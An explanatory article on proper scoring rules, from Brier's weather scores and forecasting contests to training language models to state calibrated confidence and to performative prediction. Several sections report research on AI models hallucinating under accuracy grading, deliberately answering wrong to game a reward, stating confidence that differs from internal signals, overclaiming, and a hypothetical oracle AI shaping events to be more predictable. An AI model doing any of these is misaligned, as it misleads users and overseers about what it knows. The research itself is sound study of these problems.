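# Proper scoring rules: rewarding forecasters and AI systems for honest probabilities

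## Which scores reward a false probability, and which reward the true one?

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probability it stated and what then happened. Meteorologists developed scoring rules around 1950 to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to find out what people in experiments believe, tournament organisers use them to rank forecasters, and AI developers use them to train and test models that state how sure they are. We can't directly observe the probability a forecaster really holds, so the score has to reward stating it. Some scores do this, but others, including some that look sensible, reward a forecaster more for stating a probability it does not believe.

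Suppose a forecaster believes that an event with two possible outcomes, such as whether it rains tomorrow, will happen with probability p, and reports probability q. An honest forecaster reports q = p. Since the forecaster does not know whether it will rain, it can only compare reports by their expected score, which is p times the score it would get if it rains plus (1 − p) times the score if it stays dry.

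### A score that pays for exaggeration

The simplest score, called the linear score, is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of q scores q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. If the probability of rain is p, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A forecaster who believes p = 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 by reporting 1. Any increase in the reported probability q raises the expected score by 2p − 1 = 0.4 times that increase, all the way up to q = 1. In general, the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. The principal, the person or institution that asks for the forecast and sets the score, therefore cannot tell a belief of 51% from one of 99%.

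A scoring rule is improper if some report other than p has a better expected score. Nelson and Bessler (1989) ran a forecasting experiment with an improper rule, using only subjects who had shown in a screening test that they valued the money at stake linearly. Over many rounds the subjects learned to exploit the rule, as the theory predicts, but inexperienced ones could miss the profitable misreport in the early rounds.

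### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The usual remedy is to square the error. The Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better, so as a reward it takes a minus sign. The forecaster expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), depends only on the belief, so the report can't change it. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, which means that only the honest report has the best expected score.

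The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if not. Here higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The table compares the three scores for a forecaster who believes p = 0.7.

| Report q | Linear (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) |
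|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The two proper scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who says 99% and turns out wrong has a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% has a score only slightly worse, 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the score keeps falling without limit as the stated probability approaches 100%. This makes the logarithmic score awkward to use for cash payments. Decision Science News, a research blog, raised the problem of a participant who scores minus infinity, and reported that Winkler (1971) treated probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 when imposing the penalty. With such a floor, the honest report no longer always has the best expected score. A forecaster whose belief is 0.998 can expect a slightly better score by reporting 1, because the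 floor caps the loss.

The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. Such a forecaster may start "hedging" or "playing the system" and predict something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", which he thought was hard or impossible in general but achievable for forecasts stated as probabilities. He wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

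Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, on three of which it rained. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range used above. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time 0.44. A forecaster who says 30% on all ten occasions is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often it rained, but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy. The ten forecasts scored better because the Brier score rewards telling the days apart as well as calibration.

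### What all proper scores have in common

Brier had found one proper score, and mathematicians then worked out the form that every proper score must take. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result to McCarthy (1956), who covered events with finitely many outcomes. Savage (1971) made proper scores part of the foundations of subjective probability and gave the representation that now bears his name. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) made this representation rigorous and extended it to general outcomes, including continuous quantities such as temperature.

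The result is easiest to see as a picture. Treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better, and put the belief p on the horizontal axis. Fix some report q. Its expected score is a straight line in p, because p enters only as a weight on two fixed payoffs. Each possible report therefore gives one line, and a forecaster with belief p wants the line that is highest at p. Now take any strictly convex curve G, that is, a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and let the line for each report q be the tangent to G at q:

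expected score of report q under belief p = G(q) + G′(q)(p − q),

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. A tangent to such a curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. So at the belief p, the tangent drawn at p reaches the curve and every other tangent falls short. The honest report wins, and its expected score is G(p).

The converse holds as well. Under a proper rule the honest report picks out the highest line at each belief, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines always bends upwards or stays straight. Gneiting and Raftery proved that, apart from a technical condition about where infinite scores may occur, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly convex G in this way. (Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing will do.)

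For the Brier score as a reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p). For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The linear score fails the test. Its expected score for honest reports is also a convex curve, p² + (1 − p)², but the line for each report has half the slope of the tangent, so it crosses the curve. At p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.58, while a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.70.

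If G has straight stretches, the rule can still be proper, but not strictly proper. For example, a rule might give a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then expects the same score from every report above one half, and so has no incentive to report 0.7 rather than 0.9. Grading a language model on accuracy alone has the same defect.

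There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, because there are infinitely many convex curves, and the choice among them matters when forecasters don't report the exact true probability. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. In expectation, the forecaster who reports 0.51 gets the better Brier score, but the one who reports 0.9 gets the better spherical score, which is also strictly proper. Savage showed that if a forecaster who believes p and reports q must always lose as much expected score as one who believes q and reports p, the loss has to be proportional to (q − p)², as it is under the Brier score.

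Seemingly harmless adjustments can also make a proper score improper. Some places have more predictable weather than others, so meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a "skill score", which measures the improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical frequency. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper. The effect may be small in practice, since Murphy (1973) showed that the gain from misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

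### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem concerns expected scores, and it leads to honest reports only under three conditions.

- The principal observes the outcome. If a judge has to decide whether the event happened, the forecaster has reason to predict the judge.
- The forecaster maximises its expected score and has no other stake. One who owns shares in an umbrella company may accept a worse score in exchange for a rainier forecast.
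- The forecaster cannot influence the event. McCarthy made this explicit in 1956, in a passage that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads already violates it.

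Experimenters have tested the condition on what the forecaster maximises most directly on people. It can fail even when the forecaster has no outside stake in the event. If the principal pays the Brier score in money, a person who dislikes risk will shade the report towards one half, because that narrows the gap between the good payment and the bad one. Economists long blamed risk aversion for the cautious reports they saw in the laboratory. To avoid this problem, Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of q gives a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. These are Brier scores subtracted from 1, so anyone who wants the best overall chance of the prize should be honest, whatever their attitude to risk.

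Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule by being honest. The experimenters told undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh the probability (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report how likely red was. The right answer was the number on the screen. Participants could win $8, and all of them were told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for each report, while another group of 60 saw no numbers about the incentives.

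Participants who saw the incentives gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Among participants who saw the incentives, more of these false reports moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme, 0% or 100%.

The payoffs suggest why. If the probability of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes the two chances to 91% and 51%, which looks like a small sacrifice for a large gain and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance whichever urn it is, and some participants wrote afterwards that they chose it for safety. The Brier score has the same weakness, because its expected loss from misreporting is (q − p)², which is tiny when q is close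 to p.

Danz and colleagues ran several variations to find the cause:

- A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report brought the rate of false reports down to 32.5%, so trouble with the arithmetic explains only part of the effect.
- In a group that learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.
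- When the experimenters dropped the talk of beliefs and asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of lotteries, most failed to pick the best pair.
- Under the older quadratic rule, which is the Brier score paid in money, explaining the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the probability was something other than 50%.

Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Misreporting can also change a study's conclusions. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of coming first when participants saw no figures for the incentives. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

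These were students playing for small sums, and the main test concerned probabilities that the experimenters had given them. Nor does the result show that improper scores are just as good, since Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones better than no payment. But their finding extends beyond one rule. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The theorem establishes that honesty is the best report, but not that the advantage is large enough for a person to notice or care about.

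### Why a prize for first place undoes a proper score

Forecasting contests break the same condition by design. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named the top 2% of entrants "superforecasters", and the data-science platform Kaggle ranks entrants on a leaderboard. Entrants want to finish ahead of the others, and a high expected score matters to them only as a means to that.

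Awarding a prize for the highest score can reward a false probability, even when the scores are strictly proper. Witkowski and colleagues show this with two forecasters and one event. One believes the probability is 0.8 and the other 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a probability of 0.2. If it instead reports a probability above 0.9, it wins if the event happens, which it believes has a probability of 0.8.

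This has happened in practice. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Even when all entrants are honest, a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning, as Witkowski and colleagues (2018) note in an earlier paper of the same title. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 and three entrants report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. One of the two wrong entrants will win whether or not the event happens. Asking more questions helps, and the forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, written with the forecaster alexrjl, makes the related point that prizes distort forecasts more when there are few questions. Giving the prize to the highest total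 score is still the most popular format, according to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024).

No fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best. Witkowski and colleagues prove this from the fact that a fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. Their answer is a lottery. Each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. After the event, the organiser gives every entrant a proper score R between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, and adjusts the chances:

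chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).

The entrants' chances of winning always add up to 1. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so it can raise its expected chance only by raising its own expected score, and under a strictly proper score the honest report does that best. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 0.505 chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 0.494 chance by reporting 0.95. The incentive now favors honesty, but it is about as small as the one that the students in Danz and colleagues' study ignored.

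In a large field, the best forecaster usually loses the lottery, because the formula never gives any of the n entrants more than a 2/n chance of winning, or 2% in a contest with 100 entrants. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. This works if the questions are independent and the entrants believe that they are. A hundred questions that all depend on the same election provide little more information than one, and no contest rule can reliably identify the best forecaster from them.

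## Does training on a proper score make language models state honest probabilities?

Developers usually grade language models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A right answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. It has a 1-in-365 chance of getting a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know.

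Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this incentive helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

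| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test because it abstained more often.

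### Charging for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. With a penalty of 1, the answers in the table would earn GPT-5-mini −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56.

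Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, wording the rule equivalently as partial credit for abstaining. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

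The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no rule stated, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores rose too.

### Rewarding a stated probability

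A penalty with a single threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a probability q that its answer is right, and subtract the Brier score from the reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. (In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer that earn high rewards more likely.) The reward is

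1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

This turns out to be the penalty scheme averaged over every threshold. Read a report of q as a decision to answer at all thresholds below q and to abstain at all thresholds above it, and give each threshold the weight 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1. A right answer then earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²,

and a wrong answer earns

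−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Under mild technical conditions, any weighting that is positive at every threshold gives a reward that favours both honest confidence and the best available answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and finally its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also trained a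 separate model to predict whether that copy's answers were right.

The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency over groups of similar reports. A calibration error of zero is perfect.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
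| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question it trained on, the RLCR model was almost perfectly calibrated and lost about one point of accuracy. Its calibration advantage carried over to other tests, where training on correctness alone had made calibration worse than no training. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on those tests was still large, at 21 percentage points, and on unfamiliar questions it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

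Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 when only correctness was rewarded, and nearly equal accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that correctness-only training also made a newer model, Qwen3-8B, more overconfident, but that existing methods for improving its calibration reduced its accuracy.

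### When failing on purpose pays

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the chance of rain, a language model partly controls the event it has to predict, because it can make its own answer less likely to be right. How the training reward combines correctness and the Brier score therefore matters.

Suppose the model reports its confidence honestly, so that q = p. Its expected Brier score is then p(1 − p), and its expected reward under RLCR is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be correct. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would then score as well as a certain right one, and better than any honest attempt at a difficult question. With the Brier term doubled, the expected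 reward would be p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On those questions, the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong with a confidence of 0 than by trying to answer correctly.

Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR avoids the problem but that the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, does not. Tan and colleagues then observed the problem when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

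| Reward | Average reward for an honest report | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus Brier alone | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, while RLCR kept it between 38% and 51%. On another mathematics set, the doubled term barely reduced accuracy, even on questions that the model usually got wrong. A bad incentive therefore doesn't always change a model's behavior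 in training, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it does.

Some of the models that stopped attempting the questions answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That confidence is honest, because the grader will mark the answer wrong, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error.

### Training models to forecast real events

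When a model is asked whether a particular event will happen, it can't improve its score by choosing an easier event. It therefore can't change the term p(1 − p), and the Brier score is safe to use as the only reward. Several groups used it in 2026 to train models that search for evidence and then state a probability.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on real events. All the questions resolved after the model's release, and filters blocked search results from after each question's cutoff date. Training lowered the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.273 to 0.286 for three other leading models.

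Even the best of the five models scored worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would have got by saying 50% every time. The researchers had made the test harder by deliberately leaving out questions that were nearly settled according to the market, and by hiding the market's prices. When the models could see the prices, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and the market itself scored 0.189. Training improved the model's calibration, but its score was still much worse than the market's.

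In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the larger GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on several dates before each event was resolved. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624, and giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. Even after training, GLM-4.5-Air also scored worse than the market.

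The trained model had learned mainly to turn evidence into better probabilities, and only a little about finding evidence. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. It was still 0.035 better when neither model saw any articles. The articles that the trained model found improved various models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

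When models are trained on questions about past events, the answers can leak into their forecasts. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that search results may postdate the forecast and that a model's original training text may contain the outcome. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking three small models about events due to resolve the next day, then training them once the results were in. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. But the models could look up betting odds, so they may have learned partly to copy the market.

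### How the training algorithm can undo a proper score

All three forecasting projects used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm generates a group of forecasts for the same question, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the model more likely to produce forecasts with positive results and less likely to produce those with negative results. Subtracting the average keeps a proper score proper, but dividing by the standard deviation can make it improper.

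Suppose an event has a probability of 80%, and half of the group report 0.8 and the other half 0.9. The Brier score favors 0.9 by 0.03 if the event happens and 0.8 by 0.17 if it doesn't. The honest report scores better on average because its advantage, though less frequent, is much larger. Weighted by probability, that advantage is 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034, compared with 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 for the exaggerated report.

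Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. The exaggerated report now scores higher 80% of the time, and the honest report scores higher by the same margin the other 20%, so training pushes the model towards exaggeration. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for large groups that gives an effective target of about 96% in this example.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first showed that this division can cause overconfidence on questions with two outcomes. Ye and colleagues found that with several outcomes, it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between options. They then trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With it, the Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse, whichever of the two was the reward. Accuracy barely changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The remedy is to leave the division out, as Ye's and Tan's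 teams both did in their main experiments.

### Does a calibrated report match an inner belief?

Calibration is the match between reports and outcomes, whereas honesty is the match between the report q and the belief p. Saying 30% for all ten of Brier's rain forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, but dishonest if the forecaster believed that rain was more likely on some days than on others. Because a low calibration error can't rule out such reports, researchers need some measure of p other than the report to test for honesty.

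Researchers can estimate a model's confidence with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether the model's answer is right from its internal activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were distorted. It also found that the forecast was largely settled before the model began writing out its reasoning.

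Smaller models show a wider gap. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes could still partly separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

A probe may pick up information the model never uses, so its output is not necessarily the model's belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

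*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead infers a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then checks how well a single stated probability can stand in for that estimate. The stated probability accounted for over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance in the best models, but was much less informative in weak ones. This is the best evidence that strong models' stated probabilities match something that also guides their other answers. However, it only shows consistency between outputs, so a model's internal confidence could still differ from what it reports.

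These results don't establish how training on a proper score affects the match between a model's stated probabilities and its beliefs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* lists such training as a next step and leaves open whether it would sharpen or degrade the internal signal.

### Questions that nobody can check

A proper score can be computed only when the outcome is known, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or the winner of an election. No one can look up whether a research plan is sound, so developers rely on another model as the judge, and the model in training is rewarded for predicting the judge's verdict instead of the truth. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists known weaknesses of such judges: they are often badly overconfident, they are sensitive to the order of the options, and a single word or symbol can fool some of them. The paper proposes calibrating the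 judge so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, but checking this also requires questions with known answers.

The alternative is to train on questions with known answers and hope that honesty carries over to other questions. The RLCR results are somewhat encouraging, but the six other tests in that study also had answer keys. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) presents a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. The paper tests this method on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics, but not on open-ended tasks.

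*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, comes closer to such tasks. Graders marked between 6.4% and 68.2% of assessments as overclaiming, depending on the model, and more capable models did not reliably overclaim less. Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model had almost the same overall score but overclaiming rates of 32.6% and 9.7%, respectively. The gap suggests that developers could reduce overclaiming without making a model less capable, but the researchers could not trace it to a particular training choice.

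## What does a proper score reward when the forecast changes the outcome?

The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. That assumption often fails, because people ask for forecasts to help them decide how to act. A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance", such as a promise, does something by being said (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). The influence can make a forecast come true, as with the loan, or make it fail, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads.

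Influence also complicates what honesty means. The forecaster no longer has a single belief p to report or misreport, because the event's probability depends on the report. If f(q) is the event's probability after report q, a report is a fixed point when f(q) = q, meaning that it is accurate once announced. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They assume that the forecaster knows f and the principal does not. They chose this standard because the principal can conclude nothing from a report of 30% if it could leave the event's probability at 5% or at 80%.

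If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, but with jumps it may have none. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak always happens without the order and never happens with it, so every possible report is wrong. A forecaster paid by the Brier score would do best to report 50%, in which case policymakers give no order and the outbreak is certain.

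### Two ways to improve a score

With influence included, the expected Brier score of report q is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the event's probability is one half. A weather forecaster cannot change the second term, but a performative forecaster can, so it can improve its score either by being more accurate or by making the event easier to predict.

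Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a young company will survive the year, and investors read the forecast. Each extra 10 percentage points in the forecast brings in enough money to raise the chance of survival by 2.5 points:

f(q) = 0.8 + 0.25(q − 0.8).

The only fixed point is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the analyst's report rises above it.

| Report q | Probability after the report | Penalty for inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
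|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.90 | 0.8250 | 0.0056 | 0.1444 | 0.1500 |
| 0.95 | 0.8375 | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 1.00 | 0.8500 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The analyst's best report is 95%, even though the analyst knows that the probability is just under 84%. This report is dishonest but performatively optimal, meaning that it has the best expected score after accounting for its influence on the outcome.

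A small departure from the honest report adds little to the penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty grows with the square of the gap between the report and the event's probability. Reporting 0.81 adds less than 0.0001 to the penalty and reduces the unpredictability by 0.0015. The analyst gains by moving further from the honest report until each additional step adds as much to the penalty as it removes from the unpredictability.

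When a confident forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, the same incentive leads forecasters to understate their confidence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay home because they have seen forecasts of near-certain victory. If the slope in the example above were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the best report would be 0.75, and the probability would then be 0.8125. In both cases the misreport moves the event's probability further from 0.5.

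### When more than one forecast would come true

An event can have several fixed points, and the score then affects which of them the forecaster announces. In Oesterheld and colleagues' main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after report q is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

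so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among the honest reports would avoid 60%, but the score gives it no reason to choose a bank that is probably safe over one that will probably collapse.

An honest report of q has an expected score of G(q), where G is the curve from the general theory of proper scores. Because G bends upwards, a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them. Under the Brier score, the fixed point furthest from one half scores highest. An asymmetric rule can give the highest score to whichever fixed point makes one particular outcome most likely.

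The safe bank and the collapse earn the same expected score only if the forecaster reports honestly. If it can say anything, its best report is a 100% chance of a run, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better). Its best report on the safe side is about 3%, for an expected score of 0.078.

Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem because some researchers have proposed "oracle AI", a highly capable system that only answers questions, as a safer alternative to one that acts. A score that rewards predictability gives such a system an incentive to make events more predictable. Hudson (2024) describes the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*, writing that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

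### How far the best report strays

Could a better choice of proper score remove the incentive? For two outcomes, treat the score as a reward and write G′ for the slope of the curve G and G″ for the rate at which that slope changes. At the best report, unless it is exactly 0 or 1,

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′ is the forecaster's influence, G′ is how much an honest forecaster's score improves as the event becomes more likely, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalizes small errors. For the Brier score, the ratio G′/G″ is q − 0.5, so the analyst's error is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125, as in the table.

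An honest report has no error, so it can be optimal only if f′ or G′ is zero at that point. Under the Brier score, this means that either the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, so optimal reports strictly between 0 and 1 are almost never fixed points.

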